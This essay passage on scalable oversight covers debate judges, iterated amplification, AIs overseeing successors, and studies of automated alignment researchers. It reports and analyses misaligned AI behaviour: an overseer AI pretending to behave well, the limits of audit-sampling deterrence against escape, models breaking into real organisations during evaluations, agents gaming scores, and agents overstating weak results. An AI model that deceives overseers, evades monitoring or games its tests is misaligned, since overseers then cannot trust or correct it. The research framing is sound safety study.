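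Very weak judges may do better when AI experts cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI experts work through their disagreement step by step and then present what they had agreed on. This beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did worse than debate with two stronger judges, by 3.7% and 2.8%. If the experts share an error, cooperation gives the judge even less chance to notice it than debate does.

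*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before a debate, to separate the debate's effect from what they already knew. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.61%, so they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. On related subtopics it rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, but that gain was not statistically significant (reported p = 1.0). Results for AI judges were mixed. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

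A judge's accuracy determines how well a test can distinguish a sound system from a faulty one. Let *a* be the chance that the judge marks any given answer correctly, whether the answer is right or wrong. Then:

difference in marks = true difference × (2a − 1)

Suppose a sound system answers 90% of questions correctly and a faulty one answers 60%, a difference of 30 percentage points. A judge who is right 84% of the time would find a difference of about 20 points. A judge who is right 58% of the time, close to what human judges reached in the 2026 experiment, would find about 5. Builders could still detect the 5-point difference by asking many more questions, as long as the judge's mistakes are random.

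If the faulty system is persuasive enough, the judge may accept its answers as often as the sound system's, or more often. Suppose the judge still accepts 58% of right answers and 42% of the sound system's wrong ones, but accepts 60% of the faulty system's wrong answers because it argues so well. The judge then accepts 56.4% of the sound system's answers and 58.8% of the faulty system's, and asking more questions makes the builders more confident in the worse system.

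All of these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers could look up or calculate. An honest debater in the 2023 debates could end a dispute by quoting the passage, which wouldn't work for a question like whether a copied mind is the same person as the original. A dishonest debater could also give an argument with a hundred plausible steps, one of them wrong. The honest debater might be sure the conclusion was false but unable to find the bad step. Researchers call such an argument *obfuscated*. Philosophy has many arguments whose conclusions nearly everyone rejects without agreeing on where the mistake is.

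Builders could make these experiments more like philosophy by choosing problems whose answers are provable but strike most people as wrong. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows which door hides the prize, opens a different door without it. Switching to the remaining door wins two-thirds of the time, but many people insist that it makes no difference. People could act as both debaters on less famous problems like this one, and researchers could measure how often the judges move from the intuitive answer to the right one. If debate failed even on these problems, it would be a poor way to grade answers to harder philosophical questions. Success would be encouraging only for questions whose answers can be proved.

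### Human philosophers have no checker either

People have done philosophy for thousands of years without an accepted way to check their answers, and they seem to have made progress. If so, builders may be asking too much when they want a way to check an AI's philosophical answers. Dai's own account supports part of this argument. He observes that people used philosophy to develop the methods of science, logic and decision theory, and could then answer many questions with those methods instead of philosophy.

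But this kind of progress often consisted of finding a way to check answers. One commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* argued that philosophers are good at asking questions and splitting off manageable pieces for other sciences, but terrible at answering them. Another replied that physics is largely philosophy of the material world, so philosophy has provided answers. On either view, people became confident in the answers once they could test them by experiment or proof. A self-evaluating design is meant to settle questions such as what is ultimately worth having, and nobody has found such a test for most of them.

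A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, a 2023 post by Dai, proposed a more practical check. The commenter argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality, so good philosophy should make its practitioners better at difficult things, such as building institutions. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify and who had ever done it successfully. The commenter answered that practical work had made their own values and decisions much less confused.

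A similar test could work for an AI's views on evidence and decisions. If a system's theory of probability is bad, its forecasts will tend to be bad too, and builders can count the failures. The test works much less well for ethics, because a company or a government can prosper with terrible values. The commenter also thought there might be no correct way to do philosophy. In that case the builders could not mark answers as right or wrong, but they could still ask whether the overseer would endorse them on reflection, which is the standard Christiano's design already uses.

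Human philosophers' mistakes were also easier to survive, because philosophers disagreed with one another, few could impose their conclusions on everybody, and later generations could reject what earlier ones had accepted. A philosopher who was wrong about animal minds in 1650 did a lot of harm by influencing other people's habits, but people could change those habits. An AI that took charge of all available resources because of one mistaken conclusion might leave no one able to correct the mistake.

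The reply is therefore more convincing for an AI that contributes arguments than for one that acts on its own verdicts. An AI might point out an ambiguity in an old argument, or describe a case in which two popular principles conflict. These are often much easier to recognise than to discover. Parfit's readers could see that his principles led to the Repugnant Conclusion, though few would have noticed it on their own, but they still had to decide which principle to give up.

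## Can each generation of AI test the next?

Developers who can't judge a system's answers alone could ask another AI to help. Christiano relied on this idea in his exchange with Dai. He thought the argument for expecting a catastrophe depended on a large gap in power between an AI and the people overseeing it, and he expected other AIs to fill that gap. If developers improve their systems in small steps, the system they are worried about, agent Z, always follows an agent Y that is nearly as clever and that people already control.

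### Agent Y and agent Z

Suppose Z's design has a flaw that would let Z produce an answer that harms whoever opens it. Y may find the flaw before anyone switches Z on. In *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*, Christiano asked whether an agent can exploit a flaw as soon as it recognises that the flaw is possible, or whether some earlier version of the agent would notice it. By "earlier" he meant less clever, with less time to think, with fewer ways to affect the world, or under closer supervision. If any of these versions can notice and explain the flaw, people can fix it. He could not think of a flaw that would escape all of them, though he admitted that this was not much reassurance.

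Y can also improve the safeguards without having a particular flaw in mind. Christiano therefore thought that builders only really have to deal with a system slightly cleverer than the designer of its safeguards, not one far cleverer.

If the flaw survives, the defences from Christiano's example of a malicious answer still apply. Agents about as clever as Z review its answers, and anything that escapes has to contend with AIs of nearly equal ability. Christiano made a similar point about the first human-level AI in *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, an 80,000 Hours interview from his time at OpenAI. He said that such an AI could not go online and seize every computer, because much dumber AIs would already have taken the easy ones.

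All of this works only if Y itself does not turn against its overseers. If Y were only pretending to behave well, it could leave the flaw unreported and approve the harmful answer.

An honest Y could also fail. Christiano himself mentioned one exception, an attack that an agent can notice only if it is clever enough to think of it. A philosophical mistake might not look like an attack. If developers trained Y and Z similarly, the same bad argument about which computer programs can suffer might convince both, and Y would sincerely approve Z's answer.

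Builders can't count on early warning even for more ordinary faults. After its models broke into real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, Anthropic said that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that can't be solved by attacking only the permitted targets. The incidents count against the hope that someone will notice each flaw before a model exploits it. But nobody lost control permanently, so they are consistent with Christiano's other claim, that people can contain a failure by one system among many.

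### Iterated amplification

Christiano developed the idea into a training method called *iterated amplification*. At first, a person is more capable than the AI and can train it directly. As the AI approaches human ability, the person oversees the training of a stronger version with several copies of the current AI as assistants. By the end, the person contributes very little, and copies of the current AI do most of the overseeing.

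*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, explains how the overseers stay ahead. In the amplification step, builders run many copies of an agent together, or run them for longer. In the distillation step, they train a new agent that is stronger than a single copy but much weaker than the whole group. For example, one agent might be at 60 on the ability scale used earlier, and a group of its copies at 80. The builders train a new agent to reach 70, and a group of its copies reaches 90. That group then oversees an agent at 80, so the overseers are always ten points ahead.

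The group can't afford to examine everything the new agent does, so it examines a random sample very thoroughly and punishes any subversion harshly. Let q be the chance of an examination, g what the agent would gain by subversion, and L what it would lose if caught. The agent has no reason to try if:

q × L > (1 − q) × g

If the group examines one action in a hundred, the loss must be more than 99 times the gain. This works only while the overseers can impose the loss, so it won't deter an agent that could escape for good with a single action. The overseers also need to understand why the agent acted as it did, and the FAQ describes getting comprehensible explanations of an AI's thinking as a major open problem.

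Combining well-behaved agents can also create new faults. Suppose a company wants more revenue from its videos. One group of agents proposes increasing the number of views, and another group, which doesn't know why views matter, raises the count by counting each view three times. Similarly, in Anthropic's experiments, teams of AI agents produced solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of individual agents.

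Christiano hoped to make groups more reliable than their members. If each agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority answer of eleven agents is right about 99% of the time. But copies of the same agent are likely to make errors that are even less independent than those of the separate designs discussed earlier.

### Why the first system has to be useful

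Iterated amplification needs a first AI that people can test without help. A design that is useless while weak doesn't provide one.

Suppose developers build versions of Christiano's 2012 design, which pursues the verdict of an endless reflection, at ability levels 100, 110, 120 and 130. Suppose also that its predictions of that verdict are gibberish below 130. The version at 120 is only slightly less capable overall than the version at 130, but it is worthless as a reviewer of that version's philosophy. No earlier version can serve as agent Y for this task, so people have to review the philosophy alone, when the AI may already be capable enough to be dangerous. The weaker versions could still look for programming errors or watch for break-ins, if they had those skills.

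The FAQ avoids this problem by starting with a different kind of AI, a hypothetical question-answering system that has learned from all the data on Wikipedia and can answer new questions about people and the physical world. Builders would restrict it, for instance by limiting how long it can think about each answer, so that its overseer would recognise anything dangerous it could do. It would then help them train the next system.

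The first system's goal is also easier to check. It aims for short-term approval instead of trying to predict what someone would conclude after a thousand years. This approval is something like the rating from 1 to 5 that a person would give after watching the system act. People can supply those ratings, so builders can find out whether the system predicts them correctly.

This makes the method testable from the beginning but less ambitious. The FAQ says the agenda aims for assistants that help people do what people could already do with enough time and money, not assistants that can make centuries' worth of philosophical progress. For example, it suggests that a thousand competent people could make substantial progress on metaphilosophy in ten years, and an AI assistant might provide similar benefits much sooner and more cheaply.

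Builders who still wanted an AI that acted on someone's long reflection could use these assistants to help develop and test it. They would then face Dai's problem with better help than he assumed. How much better depends on the assistants' philosophical judgement, which people can only partly check.

### What happens over twenty handovers

Even a reliable process can fail if builders repeat it often enough. If each generation of AI has a 98% chance of passing the intended goal to the next, and nobody ever repairs an error, the chance that the goal survives twenty handovers is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. To raise that to 95%, each handover would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

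Christiano hoped that later systems would repair earlier errors. The FAQ acknowledges that if well-meaning assistants delegate to one another through a hundred layers, the last will probably have a badly distorted idea of what its user wants. Builders should therefore try to preserve corrigibility, which here includes extreme caution about whether one is really being helpful. Christiano's intuition was that a somewhat corrigible agent wants to become more corrigible, so small errors would shrink over time.

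Let sₙ be the chance that the system has the intended goal after n handovers, and r the chance that a faulty system's successor has the fault repaired. Then:

sₙ₊₁ = 0.98 × sₙ + r × (1 − sₙ)

The result depends heavily on r:

| What happens to errors | Chance that the system has the intended goal after twenty handovers |
|---|---|
| Each handover has a 50% chance of repairing an existing error | about 96% |
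| Each handover has a 10% chance of repairing an existing error | about 85% |
| Later systems inherit every error | about 67% |
| Later systems inherit every error, and the risk of a new one grows by a tenth at each handover | about 30% |

In the last row, the risk of a new error starts at 2% and reaches about 12% by the twentieth handover. This could happen if stronger systems are harder to check, or if small inherited mistakes make each generation worse at checking the next.

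Even in the top row, there is about a 33% chance that at least one of the twenty handovers introduces an error. A faulty system might do irreversible harm before its successor can have the fault repaired, and it might resist the repair. But the 67% figure assumes that every handover carries a separate risk. If the whole 2% reflects doubt about whether the method works at all, the process either fails at the first handover or never fails, and the chance of success after twenty is still 98%.

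A system also has to recognise an error before repairing it. It may easily spot a reversed sign in code, but if it has inherited a mistaken view about consciousness, it will probably regard that view as correct and pass it on. So r is probably much lower for philosophical errors than for ordinary bugs. Christiano accepted that corrigibility might not be robust, or that AIs might not be able to learn it safely, and said that in either case he would be far more pessimistic about his whole agenda.

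### Handing alignment research to AI

AI companies plan to use a similar process to produce alignment research. Google DeepMind and Anthropic expect to use AI systems to help align more capable ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examined whether the company's language models could help align themselves. Anthropic later said it might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly once Claude is better at alignment research than the best human researchers.

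*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general version of the plan. Developers first build agents that can run experiments and write code, and confirm that these agents are not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. Agent N then works with people to estimate the probability that agent N+1 is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy agent N+1, which helps to assess agent N+2. People hand over the main responsibility for the research to the agents once they are better than humans at every relevant task.

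Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this plan could end in catastrophe even if no agent sabotages the research. Researchers can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does, so they must rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty. Someone must then judge from that evidence how the AI will behave in real use. There are no clear criteria for doing this, and people may get it systematically wrong.

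Science can usually recover from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until later experiments and theory led physicists to abandon the idea. But if an assessment of agent N+1 is too optimistic, developers may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues expect such mistakes to be harder to find in research by AIs than in research by people. Training rewards agents for work that human reviewers approve, so the errors that remain tend to be ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might put "scheming" in a test file's name, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

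Developers may also mistakenly count the same evidence many times. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by agent N, each suggesting that agent N+1 is not scheming. Suppose the developers initially think there is a 20% chance that N+1 is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if N+1 is not scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.02%. If they all depend on one assumption about how AI models work, together they may provide no more evidence than one paper, in which case the chance falls only to about 11%. The developers could make this mistake even if every paper was correct about its own experiment.

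Other critics doubt that companies would carry out the plan properly. Most of the companies' human researchers work on making AI more capable, and companies might divide their AI researchers the same way, especially with a competitor only a few months behind. One reply is that devoting a constant share of AI researchers to alignment could be enough, because those AIs would improve along with the systems they study. AI labour might also help alignment more than capabilities, if computing power is the main limit on capabilities progress. Nobody knows whether either effect would be large enough.

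### Conditions for relying on AIs

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers what would have to be true before people could leave nearly all of this work to AIs, including decisions about strategy. The AIs must not be scheming, and they must do their best on long, confusing tasks whose results nobody can check, with good enough judgement to succeed. They must let people correct them or shut them down, and stay this way while doing the equivalent of decades of human work.

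Redwood Research recommends deferring to AIs that are only slightly above the minimum ability needed for the job, and that ideally think no better than top human experts. Weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. They could still work very quickly, perhaps at more than 30 times human speed, and could decide for themselves whether it was safe to build something stronger.

The proposal depends on a "Basin of Good Deference", a starting point good enough that the AIs would make their successors more aligned and wiser. In the table's terms, r would be high from the first handover. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this exists, but says it is unclear how it works or how hard it is to reach. It informally estimates that AIs with a good start would have perhaps a more than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month's lead over other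 dangers. Most of the difficulty lies in getting that good start.

To find out whether they had one, developers would test how the AIs behave. Redwood Research assumes that developers have already dealt with scheming and with AIs that behave differently because they recognise a test. Even then, it does not expect the tests to provide high assurance, because developers would have to use results from tasks they can check to predict performance on tasks they can't.

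Redwood Research wants people to keep control of long-run decisions about values, such as what to do with the resources of space. This makes the proposal less demanding than the designs Dai criticised, since the AIs don't have to settle what is ultimately worth having. But the AIs would still need to handle some philosophical questions, including which decision theory to use. Human experts disagree about many of these questions, and Redwood Research replies that a careful group of human researchers would have the same difficulty. That is a fair reply to anyone who would rather give such a group the work, but it doesn't show that the AIs or the researchers would get the answers right.

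### What automated researchers have done

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment from Anthropic's fellowship programme. The experiment covered ten faults in language models, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways to train a small model, and tried to improve its scores on several public tests.

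The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose ideas, and their ideas covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and Anthropic do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts and so partly reflected luck. The agents' methods also made instruction-following worse in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the check on the models' other abilities was too coarse to reject drops of this size.

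Another part of the study is closer to Christiano's argument, because a weaker AI worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on automated audits. The released version, which had received Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than Opus 4.8, scoring 156 against 158 on a general index of AI capabilities. People had also chosen the ten faults in advance, so Sonnet 5 did not have to discover them.

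A monitor found that the agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Chen and colleagues reported no methods that came from these attempts, but they warned that the agents had not been trying hard to avoid detection.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work with no automatic score. Agents running Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each of the main questions from two unpublished papers. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

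The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they found nearly all the same problems. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

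The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. In this case, the AI reviewers were quite good at noticing faults, but the agents were bad at fixing them. The hopeful outcomes in the table depend on AIs doing both well.

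Neither study shows that an AI can check answers to questions that have no measurable answer. Chen and colleagues' experiment relied on faults that people already knew how to measure. The paper version, more cautiously titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), acknowledges that the results may not generalise to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Kirgis and colleagues' work comes closer, because it required judgement about what counts as a good answer. But their graders had spent months on the same questions and could recognise a bad paper, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of what a person would conclude after a thousand years of reflection.

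Researchers could still measure part of what agent Y would need to do. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with the help of AI agents. Philosophers could similarly plant errors in a long argument written by a stronger model, such as a change in the meaning of "person" halfway through, and see whether a weaker model finds them. They could then increase the difference in ability between the models until the weaker one began to miss the errors. The results would apply only to kinds of error that philosophers already know how to plant.
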